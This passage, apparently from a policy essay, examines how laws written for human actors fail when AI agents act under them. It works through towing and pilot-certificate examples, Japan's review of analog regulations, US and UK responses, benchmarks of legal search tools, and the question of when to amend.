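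Under clause 2, the duty to look is probably a barrier, since a good camera can read a parking permit as well as an attendant can. The duty to believe could lead to nominal oversight. The company might pay one licence holder to approve all 400 orders, which would leave him little time to form a belief about any of them.

Clause 3 requires that someone knew the car had permission to be there. If the agent misread the permit, nobody knew. Even if the agent had read it correctly, software cannot be imprisoned.

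The search flags "driver" and "he" in clause 4, but this is a false alarm. The driver is the person whose car was removed, and the landowner must pay regardless of who or what ordered the removal. The clause passes for this deployment, but it would have failed if the auditor had also listed driverless taxis, because a parked driverless taxi has no driver to compensate.

The search finds nothing in clause 5, which contains the most serious problem. About one owner in ten appeals, so the council receives four appeals a day, and its staff can decide eight. With the agent, it would receive 40. After five working days, 160 appeals would be waiting, which is four weeks' work, and the cars would stay in the pound in the meantime. The council could meet the seven-day deadline only because attendants on foot work slowly. None of the three usual labels fits this failure, because the clause still binds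 the council but the council cannot comply.

| Clause | Search hits | Purpose | Likely failure | Harm × likelihood × how soon | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | Return cars quickly after a mistake | More appeals than staff can decide | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | Charge for each removal to pay for appeals staff |
| 1 | he, licence, individual | Ensure competence; give the council someone to discipline | Loophole or barrier, depending on who "orders" | 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 | Treat the company as ordering the removal, and license it if its system passes a test |
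| 3 | knowing, imprisonment | Deter dishonest removals | Loophole | 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 | Add a lesser offence of failing to take reasonable steps |
| 2 | look, he, believes | Catch mistakes before the car goes | Barrier or nominal oversight | 1 × 3 × 3 = 9 | Require a clear image and a check against the list of permits |
| 4 | driver, he | Compensate the victim | None | – | None |

The scores are rough. A second auditor might rate the harm from clause 3 as a 3, which would tie it with clause 1. Auditors should therefore use the scores to decide which clauses to discuss first, but should not ignore a clause because it scored low.

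The repair to clause 1 shows why the auditor should test each repair. Treating the company as the one ordering the removal closes the loophole, but it also creates a barrier if the council can still license only individuals. The city therefore has to let the council license companies at the same time.

### Japan's search for analog regulations

Japan has carried out a national audit, provision by provision, to find "analog regulations". The Digital Agency's *Review of analog regulations Initiatives by Local Governments* defines these as rules that assume methods such as checking something by eye, attending training in person or posting a certificate on paper. The government began the audit in 2021 because the population is shrinking and there are too few workers to do all this checking.

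By March 2025, officials had identified 9,669 such provisions, according to the minutes in the Digital Agency's *Technology-based Council for Promotion of Regulatory Reform (Part 3)* (2025). Ministries were willing to review about 8,600 without testing any technology first. For another 1,043, many of them safety rules, they wanted evidence that the technology would work as well as a person. They committed to testing 586 of these themselves, but then decided that 37.7% of those did not need a test. In some cases, they had only wanted to test whether people could use a video call.

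Many of the repairs were modest. The environment ministry clarified its standards for waste sites by sending local governments a list of eight kinds of technology they could use to inspect retaining walls and similar structures. In the city of Kimitsu, drones now help inspect road bridges that previously had to be examined up close by eye, and the Digital Agency (2026) reports that this has saved time and money.

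Some tests showed that the human method had been poor. The city of Machida had checked its water pipes by looking at the outside of a sample, and after a set period it replaced all the pipes, including the sound ones. X-rays and endoscopes showed the rust inside, so the city could replace only the damaged sections. A rule that requires inspection by eye may therefore require a worse inspection than its purpose calls for.

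By March 2026 the government had reviewed 98% of the national rules on its list, according to the Digital Agency's *Technology-based Council for Promotion of Regulatory Reform, Part 4* (2026). The council held its last meeting that month, and its chairman suggested that AI might make a similar body necessary again.

He is probably right. The reviewers concentrated on rules that require eyes, physical presence or paper, and most of the legal fixes seem to change how an inspector gets information, while a person still decides whether the bridge is safe. The reviewers would have flagged the word "look" in the towing rule, but probably not "believes" or "knowing". They were also looking for obstacles to technology, so they had little reason to notice a penalty that would no longer bind anyone.

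Two of Japan's practices are still worth copying. The Digital Agency's *Manual for Inspection and Review of Analog Regulations by Local Governments* (2022), now in version 3.1, comes with a sample form and a keyword tool so that a town can audit its own rules. Officials also screen new bills. In one batch of 59 bills, according to the Digital Agency, they found 140 possible analog provisions in 27 of them and checked each with the ministry responsible. Screening a bill takes much less work than amending an Act, and the drafters are still available to explain what they meant.

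### The White House request of September 2025

In September 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published a request in the Federal Register asking the public to identify rules that rest on "assumptions about human-operated systems". It observed that most federal rules predate modern AI and often make such assumptions. For instance, they may assume that someone can trace a decision to a human's reasons, or that a product will not change after it has passed its tests.

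The office described five kinds of barrier. A "regulatory mismatch" is a rule based on a human practice, such as constant supervision, though an agency could often achieve the rule's goal by applying it flexibly. "Structural incompatibility" means the law itself depends on a human, for example by requiring a human decision-maker. The other three are unclear rules, rules aimed directly at AI, and organisational problems such as staff who don't know what powers they have.

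The distinction between mismatches and structural incompatibility is the most useful part of the request because it shows who can act. An agency can deal with many mismatches through a waiver, an exemption or a pilot program, as the truck regulator did with warning triangles. Where an agency lacks that flexibility, structural incompatibility may require Congress to change the law or the agency to rewrite its regulations.

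But a waiver can only remove a duty, so it cannot close a loophole by imposing a duty on somebody new. The SANDBOX Act, a bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, has the same limit because it would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules. The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* describes the bill as an "unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation".

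The request had the same bias. All six of its questions were about barriers to AI, and none were about duties or penalties that would no longer apply to anyone if an AI agent did the work. Volpe's reviewers, by contrast, had searched the truck rules for loopholes as well as barriers. A towing company answering the request would complain about clauses 1 and 2, but would have no reason to mention clause 3, which could no longer be used against it, or clause 5, which is the council's problem. *Comments from the Electronic Privacy Information Center*, a reply from the privacy group EPIC, rejected the premise that existing laws hinder AI and called them a necessary protection for the people AI affects.

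The request drew 793 comments. The White House had told the office to work with agencies on whatever the public identified, but it is unclear how much has changed as a result. *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, the government's AI page, lists later executive orders, including one from December 2025 on a national policy framework and one from June 2026 on advanced AI. Their titles do not suggest a review of individual rules. NHTSA's proposals on brake pedals and tyre labels are the kind of change the office wanted, but NHTSA had started asking about those barriers in 2018, before the request.

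### The Law Commission's sorting by features of AI

In its 2025 discussion paper, the Law Commission instead sorted legal problems by the features of AI that cause them, such as autonomy, opacity, people's reliance on AI and the use of training data. It proposed no reforms, because the paper was meant to raise awareness and help identify the areas that most need work.

This method is good at finding problems in judge-made rules, which have no clauses to search. For example, a negligence claim depends on whether the harm was foreseeable, so the commission asks how an AI system's autonomy affects what its makers could foresee. An auditor who searched only statutes would miss that question. But the paper does not give a council a list of clauses to amend.

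The two methods work well together. After testing each clause of the towing rule, the auditor could go through the commission's list of features. On reaching opacity, the auditor would find a problem that the table missed, because no clause requires anyone to give reasons for a removal, perhaps because an owner could always ask the attendant. With the agent, an owner might have to appeal without knowing why the car was towed.

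### Searching statutes with language models

Reading a whole legal code takes people a long time. Lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months compiling a survey of the states' unemployment insurance laws. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) used that survey in *Benchmarking Legal RAG* to test three AI tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether a state has a particular rule. Two were commercial products, and the third, STARA, was a research tool that some of the same researchers had helped build.

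| Tool | Answers correct | Share of real provisions found | Share of reported provisions that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering yes every time | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 91% | 50% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 29% | 69% |
| STARA | 83% | 87% | 76% |
| STARA, after correcting the survey | 92% | 89% | 94% |

The last row accounts for mistakes the lawyers had made. STARA reported 181 provisions that were not in their survey, and 135 of them were real. Afane and colleagues did not check the commercial tools' apparent errors as thoroughly, so the corrected figures should not be compared with the others. But in the sample they checked, only 5 of Westlaw AI's 47 apparent errors were real provisions.

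For an audit, the most important measure is the share of real provisions that a tool finds. The substitution test will remove a false alarm like clause 4, but nobody will test a clause that the search missed. By that measure, Lexis+ AI is nearly useless and Westlaw AI looks good, though mainly because it flags so many provisions. STARA's 89% is probably too high, since Afane and colleagues did not look again for provisions that both the tool and the lawyers had missed.

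Two questions accounted for 24 of STARA's 69 misses. The researchers had filtered the laws by keyword to save computing time, and the filter removed some provisions with unusual wording before the language model could read them. STARA missed other rules because they were in regulations or official interpretations, which it did not search. It also reported some rules that had expired but were still printed in the code. An auditor can avoid much of this by skipping the filter, adding the regulations and telling the tool which date to use. Running a search in two different ways is also worthwhile. Lexis+ AI changed 12 of its 24 answers to one set of questions when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty.

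The tool should also show the auditor several candidate provisions. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025), which introduced the same set of questions, reports that a search put the right provision in its top five results 93% of the time, but the language model then cited the right one only 73% of the time. Those figures come from a sample of just 30 answers. An auditor also should not rely on a model's memory of the law. In *CLaw* (2025), a test on Chinese statutes, the best model recalled the correct article number only 58.8% of the time.

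Newer models probably do better on all of these tests. But the tests only cover rules that are stated in a statute, such as whether a state can recover food-stamp debts from unemployment pay. An auditor also has to find what a statute leaves unstated, and a model that is accurate on stated rules may not be accurate at this. For example, a tool that finds every mention of "driver" could still miss clause 5.

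An auditor could measure this by running the tool on the truck rules and comparing its list with the one Volpe's reviewers made by hand. Volpe's report may have been in the model's training data, so adding some invented clauses with known faults would be sensible, as an agency does when it plants errors among its reviewers' cases.

### Assumptions in case law and custom

Even a perfect search of the statutes would miss assumptions that courts have added. For example, judges decided in *Pintarich* that a decision requires a mental process, and in *Carltona* that civil servants can act in a minister's name. The auditor therefore has to look up how courts have read each important clause. A language model can help, as long as someone checks its citations.

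Custom is harder to find because much of it is in manuals or in people's habits. When Saitama Prefecture buys land, consultants measure the property to calculate the owner's compensation. According to the Digital Agency, a trial found that laser scanners could do the job, and that a three-dimensional model was easier to explain to owners than a hand-drawn plan. But the detailed methods were in the prefectures' manuals, and the paperwork still required two-dimensional drawings. Little would change unless the consultants wanted to stop using tape measures. An official told the council that working practice might be more analog than regulators had expected.

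The towing rule could depend on custom too. Suppose the attendants always give a driver ten minutes to unload before ordering a removal. No clause requires this, and no court has discussed it, because nobody has needed to complain. An agent that follows clause 2 exactly would order the tow truck in the first minute. The auditor is unlikely to discover the custom without spending a morning with an attendant.

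## Whether to amend early, wait for the courts or keep the act human

The case for auditing the law early does not require anyone to amend it early. It runs like this:

1. Many rules rest on a human assumption that their wording does not reveal.
2. AI agents will do the acts those rules govern.
3. Some of the rules will then fail without many people noticing.
4. Repairs cost more once businesses depend on the failure.
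5. Lawmakers should therefore look for these rules before agents act under them.

Few people would dispute that some laws assume a human decision-maker. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, argue that the law of authorship, inventorship and liability rests on an "often unstated" assumption that someone can trace a work or a harm to a human. Audits can show how much such assumptions matter, and some results are reassuring. Volpe's reviewers found possible problems in only two vehicle standards for automated cars of ordinary design, and Japan's ministries were willing to review most of their analog provisions without testing any technology. Audits also revealed that the truck rules never explicitly require a driver.

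It is harder to predict when agents will arrive and in what form. Britain's 2018 Act on compensation for crashes in self-driving cars applies only to vehicles that a minister has listed. By February 2026 ministers had not listed any, according to APIL's *A response by the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers* (2026). Parliament had prepared for self-driving cars, but cars that steer themselves under a driver's supervision came first. This is good evidence against amending early but weaker evidence against an audit, because an auditor can record a problem and leave the text alone until the technology is clearer. Office work requires less prediction, because agents already buy goods and, in Utah, renew prescriptions.

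A government that waits for complaints will hear mostly about barriers, because barriers cost companies money and companies complain about them. Aurora knew that the triangle rule was a problem long before it had a driverless truck in service. Police in San Bruno noticed a loophole as soon as they looked for a driver to ticket, but the people who lose from a loophole or from nominal oversight often don't know that they have lost anything. Borrowers had no way of knowing that nobody had read the affidavits against them, and a job candidate whom software rejects may never learn that software was involved.

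The claim that late repairs cost more has the least evidence. Geoffrey Vos, the most senior civil judge in England and Wales, believes it is true of his own profession. In the *John Lehane Memorial Lecture*, Vos (2026) urged lawyers to set limits on AI before its economic advantages settle every question, "perhaps too late". A few cases support him. Texas exempted legal software within months of a court ruling against it, and California narrowed its draft rules on automated decisions after businesses objected. EPIC argues that removing protections now would punish companies that paid to comply with them. A company that had built its business on a loophole could make much the same complaint when a legislature closed the loophole.

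### What waiting is worth

The economic case for waiting is that lawmakers learn in the meantime. Fruits, Sperry and Stout (2025), in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, call this the "option value" of waiting. A regulator that writes a detailed rule before anyone knows how a technology will develop may lock in a bad rule and lose the chance to learn from what companies try.

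They cite a 1974 article by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, which showed that uncertainty is a reason to delay an irreversible decision. Arrow and Fisher were writing about whether to develop wild land, and their reasoning favoured leaving the land alone. Using it against regulation means assuming that a rule is harder to undo than the industry that grows up without it. That is sometimes true, since obsolete rules can survive for decades. But a legislature can repeal a rule quickly if it wants to, whereas closing a loophole may mean shutting down a service that a million people use.

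On a rough calculation, the disagreement depends on *p*, the chance that a suspect provision ever causes trouble, and *k*, the cost of repairing it late as a multiple of the cost of repairing it now. Amending immediately is cheaper than waiting if *p* × *k* is greater than 1. Suppose 60 out of 200 suspect provisions will cause trouble, so *p* is 0.3, and late repairs cost five times as much as early ones. If an early amendment costs one unit, waiting costs 300 units and amending all 200 provisions now costs 200. If an audit costs 20 units and picks out 80 provisions, including 50 of the 60 that will cause trouble, the total is 150 units, with 20 for the audit, 80 for early amendments and 50 for late repairs to the ten it missed.

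If late repairs cost only twice as much, waiting and auditing both come to 120 units, so someone who believes late repairs are cheap has a good reason to skip the audit. The calculation leaves out the harm people suffer while a loophole stays open, which favours acting sooner, and the risk that lawmakers botch an early repair, which favours waiting.

### Leaving it to the courts

Judges rule on events that have already happened, so they don't have to guess how agents will behave. They also developed the law of negligence and can extend it without waiting for a legislature. The fullest recent argument that the courts will be enough is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a 130-page statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues on who is liable when AI causes harm that nobody intended. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts that Vos chairs, published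 it in July 2026.

The Taskforce concluded that contract and negligence can handle most cases. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system in the way an employer is for an employee. But Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the Taskforce thought it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for a system's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

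English law imposes "non-delegable" duties on employers, hospitals and others, who still owe these duties when someone else does the work. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that, in the Taskforce's view, anyone who owes such a duty would probably be liable for harm from an AI system even if they had not been negligent in using it. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) gives an example from the statement in which an NHS trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer of its AI tool. The patient can therefore sue the trust without Parliament having to amend any legislation.

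The drafters admit to gaps. Matthew Lavy, who led them, told the Law Gazette that harm can result even when using the system was reasonable. Strict liability under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 does not cover pure software, although the Law Commission is reviewing that law. Where strict liability does not apply and nobody is at fault, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", so the victim bears the loss.

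Causation is also hard to prove, because it may be impossible to establish why an opaque system did what it did. Lavy considers this gap more theoretical than real. He points out that courts found a way to help people with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, who often could not prove which of several employers had exposed them to the fatal fibres. But in 2006 the House of Lords limited each employer's liability to a share of the damages, and Parliament had to pass a statute to restore full compensation.

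APIL represents the lawyers who would have to bring such claims. In its response to the draft statement, it warned that a law firm would run a very large risk by taking a case when it was uncertain how the court would approach causation, so injured people might not find a lawyer. It gives the example of a fridge that catches fire after a software update, leaving the owner with its remains but no access to the software. Injury lawyers have a financial interest in wider liability, but they are right that courts can adapt the law only if someone can afford to bring the first case.

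According to Pinsent Masons, the Taskforce also thought courts could reduce the damages awarded to a user who failed to intervene when errors first emerged. That is fair if the user ignored a clear warning, but it would be unfair if their oversight was nominal. A court would need to examine the user's job closely to tell which case it had.

The Taskforce's omissions matter more for an audit. Bristows' *Can AI be sued?* notes that the draft did not cover criminal law, public law or wider regulation. The offence in the harbour law, the minister who must be "satisfied" and the pilot's licence all fall outside it. Judges have less freedom with these provisions because Parliament wrote them, and courts generally resolve real doubt about a criminal offence in favour of the accused.

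The Taskforce does not really oppose early audit, since it in effect audited one part of the law and found that most of it could stay as it was. It examined how the law would apply to AI failures before any English court appeared to have applied negligence to one, and Vos says he "cannot over-emphasise" the importance of early clarity about liability.

### Clearing the barriers

Technology companies want the search to focus on rules that hinder them. In October 2025 their trade group TechNet (2025) responded to a request from the White House science office, OSTP (2025), to identify outdated rules. TechNet argued that many rules needlessly require a human to do what software could do, and proposed replacing those requirements with standards for results. For example, a driverless car would have to match or beat the safety record of human drivers, but it would not need manual steering controls.

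Critics sometimes underestimate this position because the harm a barrier does is easy to overlook. Nobody can identify the person who would have survived if a safer car had been on the road. Exemptions are also slow. Fruits and colleagues describe how General Motors asked NHTSA in January 2018 to exempt a self-driving car based on the Chevrolet Bolt. The agency took 15 months to ask for public comment, and the company withdrew its request in 2020 without getting a decision.

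Fruits and colleagues also argue that technology-neutral laws already cover most of the harm AI could do. Their best example is discrimination. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup settled a federal case for $365,000 after the government alleged that its recruiting software automatically rejected older applicants. The government could use the existing law, which prohibits discrimination whether a manager or a program rejects the applicant. But this argument does not apply to rules that only a human can break, such as the duties in the truck rules.

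Fruits and colleagues' model for waiting is a 2004 law on commercial spaceflight. Congress largely barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from regulating the safety of people aboard private spacecraft unless a serious incident occurred. The industry then grew quickly, and they believe the FAA now has enough data to write good rules.

The precedent fits AI agents poorly in one respect. Space tourists had to consent in writing after the operator explained the risks, and the FAA kept its power to protect everyone else, but a motorist whose car an agent has towed did not consent. The ban has also outlasted its purpose as a learning period. Congress set it to end in 2012 and has extended it several times, most recently to 2028. An industry that has grown without a rule will usually ask to continue without it, which supports the claim that laws are harder to repair late.

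Both submissions ask for an audit. TechNet wants a formal process to find rules written for "static, human-operated systems", and Fruits and colleagues want agencies to audit their regulations systematically. They differ from other supporters mainly in what they would look for. TechNet accepts new rules for AI where existing law has a demonstrable gap. Demonstrating a gap requires looking for one, so by TechNet's own test the audit should search for gaps too.

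### Keeping the human as the protection

EPIC asked the White House to withdraw its request. It agreed that legislators had passed many laws without considering AI, but saw this as a reason for more protection, not less. The consumer group Public Citizen (2025) added that the United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so statutes on consumer protection, civil rights and the environment are the only meaningful safeguards people have. It observed that American AI companies had reached record valuations under those laws, which makes it hard to believe the laws are crippling them.

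Most of the statutes on Public Citizen's list, such as the Civil Rights Act, bind a company whether or not a human makes the decision. An audit would leave them unchanged, so defending them does not settle what to do about requirements for brake pedals or a doctor's review. EPIC's argument matters most where a human requirement protects people in a way that nobody wrote down. For example, the cost of having a doctor review each claim once discouraged Cigna from refusing small ones. An auditor who recorded that review as a barrier, because software can read a list of diagnoses, would have unknowingly removed that protection.

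Some scholars hold that certain decisions should stay with humans however good machines become. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that the usual defence of human judgment, that people catch errors machines miss, will fail as machines improve. They rely instead on a principle of democratic equality, under which people who make decisions should be exposed to decisions of the same kind, so that the judge and the judged could in principle change places. Because a machine cannot become a defendant as a human juror can, they hold that it should not sit on a jury, even if its verdicts were more accurate, until machines can also be defendants.

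A later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023), connects this exposure with mercy. People can show mercy because they can imagine needing it, and the article argues that mercy cannot be automated, even in principle.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* that it matters whether judges can change places with the people they judge because this serves other ends, which AI judges might achieve in another way. This is persuasive if the end is restraint. Human judges may need to imagine themselves on trial to avoid being cruel, but developers could perhaps build a system that avoids cruelty without this step. The reply is less persuasive if the end is self-government, since citizens would no longer be judging one another.

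Applied strictly, the principle would also disqualify some human officials from decisions they now make. A citizen who decides deportation cases can never be deported, and a well-paid judge is unlikely to need food stamps. The principle is a better argument for keeping human jurors in criminal trials than for keeping a human in every office that issues permits.

Vos uses consent as the test, which is easier to apply. eBay resolves about 60 million disputes a year, 90% of them without human intervention, and Vos sees no objection in principle to a machine deciding if competent commercial parties agree to it. But where someone has not agreed, Vos thinks the right to a human judge is so deeply entrenched that only legislation could remove it. The same test would suggest more caution about a tax office than about an online shop, since people don't choose their tax office.

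Vos finds it hardest to distinguish a decision that a machine makes from one it merely helps with. He expects that a judge with 1,000 recommendations to consider will end up approving them under pressure of time and money. A law that reserves a decision to humans therefore also needs to specify what the human has to do.

### Five repairs to the pilot rule

American aviation regulations require anyone acting as a required pilot to hold a pilot certificate, carry it and show it on request. The pilot generally needs a medical certificate too. Fruits and colleagues call these rules sensible for human pilots but "absurd for autonomous flight systems".

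They treat the rules as a barrier, but the wording could also create a loophole. Like the truck rules, the certificate rule specifies what a person must have to do the job. It does not require an aircraft to have a pilot; other aviation rules do that. If a regulator waived those rules to allow autonomous aircraft and left this one unchanged, nobody would need to hold a certificate for a flight without a pilot.

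Suppose a company wants an AI agent to fly parcels between two regional airports in a small aircraft with nobody aboard. The table shows what each of five repairs would do to the certificate rule.

| Repair | Failure it suits | Main cost | The pilot rule after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deem the agent to be the actor | A barrier that comes from a definition | Nobody to punish unless another rule names someone | The agent counts as the pilot |
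| Move the duty to the owner or deployer | Loophole | The company pays for errors it may be unable to prevent | The company must hold a certificate for its system |
| Require a result | A barrier that comes from a prescribed method | A great deal of evidence | The aircraft must be at least as safe as piloted ones |
| Specify a real check | Nominal oversight | Staff, and fewer flights for each of them | A certified supervisor can take control and watches a limited number of aircraft |
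| Reserve the act to humans | Loss of a protection that only a human can give | Whatever the agent would have done better | A human pilot must be aboard |

Deeming an AI agent to be the person a law names is the quickest amendment to draft. But an agent deemed to be a pilot would have to hold a certificate and pass a medical examination, so the drafters would also need to list the duties it is exempt from. Suspending the agent's certificate would not work as a penalty, either.

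Moving the duty to the company avoids this, because a company can hold a certificate and lose money if the regulator suspends it. In August 2025 the FAA similarly proposed making companies, rather than individually certified pilots, mainly responsible for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. Mukherjee and Chang would go further in compensation law. When nobody can separate the human's contribution from the AI's, they would make the enterprise pay without asking who caused the harm or requiring proof of fault. That seems fair to an airline that profits from every flight. It is harsher on a small firm that bought the software and can't inspect it, unless the firm can recover the money from the developer.

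TechNet's preferred repair is a required result, but it is hard to prove that an agent meets one. American flying outside the airlines has roughly one fatal accident per 100,000 hours. To show with 95% confidence that the agent is no worse, the company would need about 300,000 hours without a fatal accident. Twenty aircraft, each flying five hours a day, would take more than eight years to fly that many. Simulations and records of minor incidents could shorten this, but the regulator would then have to decide how well they predict fatal crashes. A required result also doesn't determine who is responsible for a crash, so another rule would have to.

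The company might instead employ a certified pilot on the ground to supervise several aircraft. Whether that is a real check depends largely on the number of aircraft. If each one needs attention 3% of the time, independently of the others, a pilot supervising ten will have two or more needing attention at once for about two minutes in every hour. With five aircraft, it is about half a minute. The true figures would be worse, because a storm could affect the whole fleet at once. A rule that only required "supervision" would let the company choose the number, and it would save money by choosing a high one.

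Requiring a pilot on board makes little sense for parcels, because it would risk a life to protect packages. It is easier to defend for passengers, because a pilot who would die in the same crash has a strong reason to be careful. This resembles Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's idea, although passengers may care more about the accident rate than about whether the pilot shares their risk.

The parcel company probably needs three of these repairs. The company should hold the certificate, so that someone answers for the flights from the first day. Deeming adds little once the company is responsible. A supervisor limited to a fixed number of aircraft could make up for the lack of evidence in the early years, and the regulator could raise that limit as safe flying hours accumulate.

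### A list of gaps to exploit

Publishing the loopholes an audit finds could speed up the harm the audit was meant to prevent, because people would learn where the loopholes are. For example, a towing company that read the audit of the city's rule would learn that it might need no licence if software ordered the removals.

Security researchers face a similar problem with software flaws, and they usually tell the developer first and publish later, often after 90 days. Legislatures cannot work that fast. California passed its statute on notices for driverless cars in 2024, and police could not use it until July 2026. Secrecy would also stop the public from commenting on the repairs, and it would not keep the loopholes hidden for long. Large companies have lawyers who can read the same statutes, and language models have made the search easy, so the people harmed by the loopholes are the most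 likely to remain unaware of them.

A finding can also cause trouble in court, because a defendant will quote an official finding that an offence does not apply to AI agents. Auditors can reduce this risk by recording both readings when the text is unclear, as with the towing licence. A legislature that amends a provision can state that the amendment implies nothing about what the old wording meant.

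A temporary attribution rule would help more. A legislature could provide that, until it has reviewed a provision, whoever deploys an agent to do an act counts as having done that act. This would make many loopholes less valuable before the list came out. It would also create some new barriers, because a company would count as doing acts that only an individual can be licensed to do, but the legislature can rely on companies to report those. The rule would not treat the deployer as having the knowledge that an offence such as fraud requires, so loopholes of that kind would stay open until the legislature dealt with them separately.
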